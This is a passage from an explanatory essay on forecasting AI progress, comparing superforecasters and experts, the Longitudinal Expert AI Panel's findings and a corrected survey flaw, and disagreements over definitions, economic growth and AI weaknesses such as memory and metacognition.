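It is hard to say whether superforecasters or specialists deserve more trust. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions from 2022 that had answers by mid-2025, and they did about equally well. Both had underestimated AI progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Experts may still be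 underestimating progress, or they may have overcorrected.

The experts also disagree widely. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A median forecast doesn't show either the disagreement or the uncertainty. They also found that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were saying.

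Forecasts of what other people will think need to be interpreted with particular care. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that the institute had reported a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 when it had asked experts what share of the panel would say it had happened. If every expert were certain that progress would be slow but expected 23% of colleagues to disagree, the survey would give the same number. The institute corrected its report.

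### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some disputes about barriers would shrink if people used the same definitions. The AAAI report includes both the finding that 76% doubt scaling will work and a chapter with the view that there are "no intrinsic obstacles" to robots with human-level abilities or better. These views are compatible, because a method can be inadequate even if nothing prevents people from inventing another.

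The forum post *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* calls AGI through scaling "technologically impossible" because of unsolved research problems. Its main example is the difficulty of learning from video, which LeCun also stresses. But the post accepts that this problem will be solved eventually, barring catastrophe, so by its own account the problem is not a lasting barrier. The post is still right that forecasts should not treat the problem as already solved.

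The definition of success matters just as much, because two people could agree on every benchmark score and still disagree about whether AI had made much progress. The 0.4% estimate by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders requires low running costs, mass-produced robots and a huge expansion of chip production. Without those three steps, the probabilities of the other seven multiply to 9%, more than 20 times as much. Success can also be measured by economic growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey of economists, AI experts and forecasters, the median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but American economic growth of only 2.5% a year. Even if AI surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks, experts expected growth of around 4%.

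Other disagreements are about facts, and evidence can settle them. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts what share of the panel would call each of seven weaknesses of AI serious at the end of 2030. The median answers were 20% for memory, 30% for reasoning, 50% for both generalisation and dealing with the physical world, and 55% for metacognition, a model's ability to recognise the limits of its knowledge. The middle half of the answers about the physical world ranged from 30% to 75%. Some experts cited driverless taxis as proof that machines can cope with it, while a roboticist on the panel thought the shortage of data was severe. How well robots work in unfamiliar homes over the next few years would show who was right.
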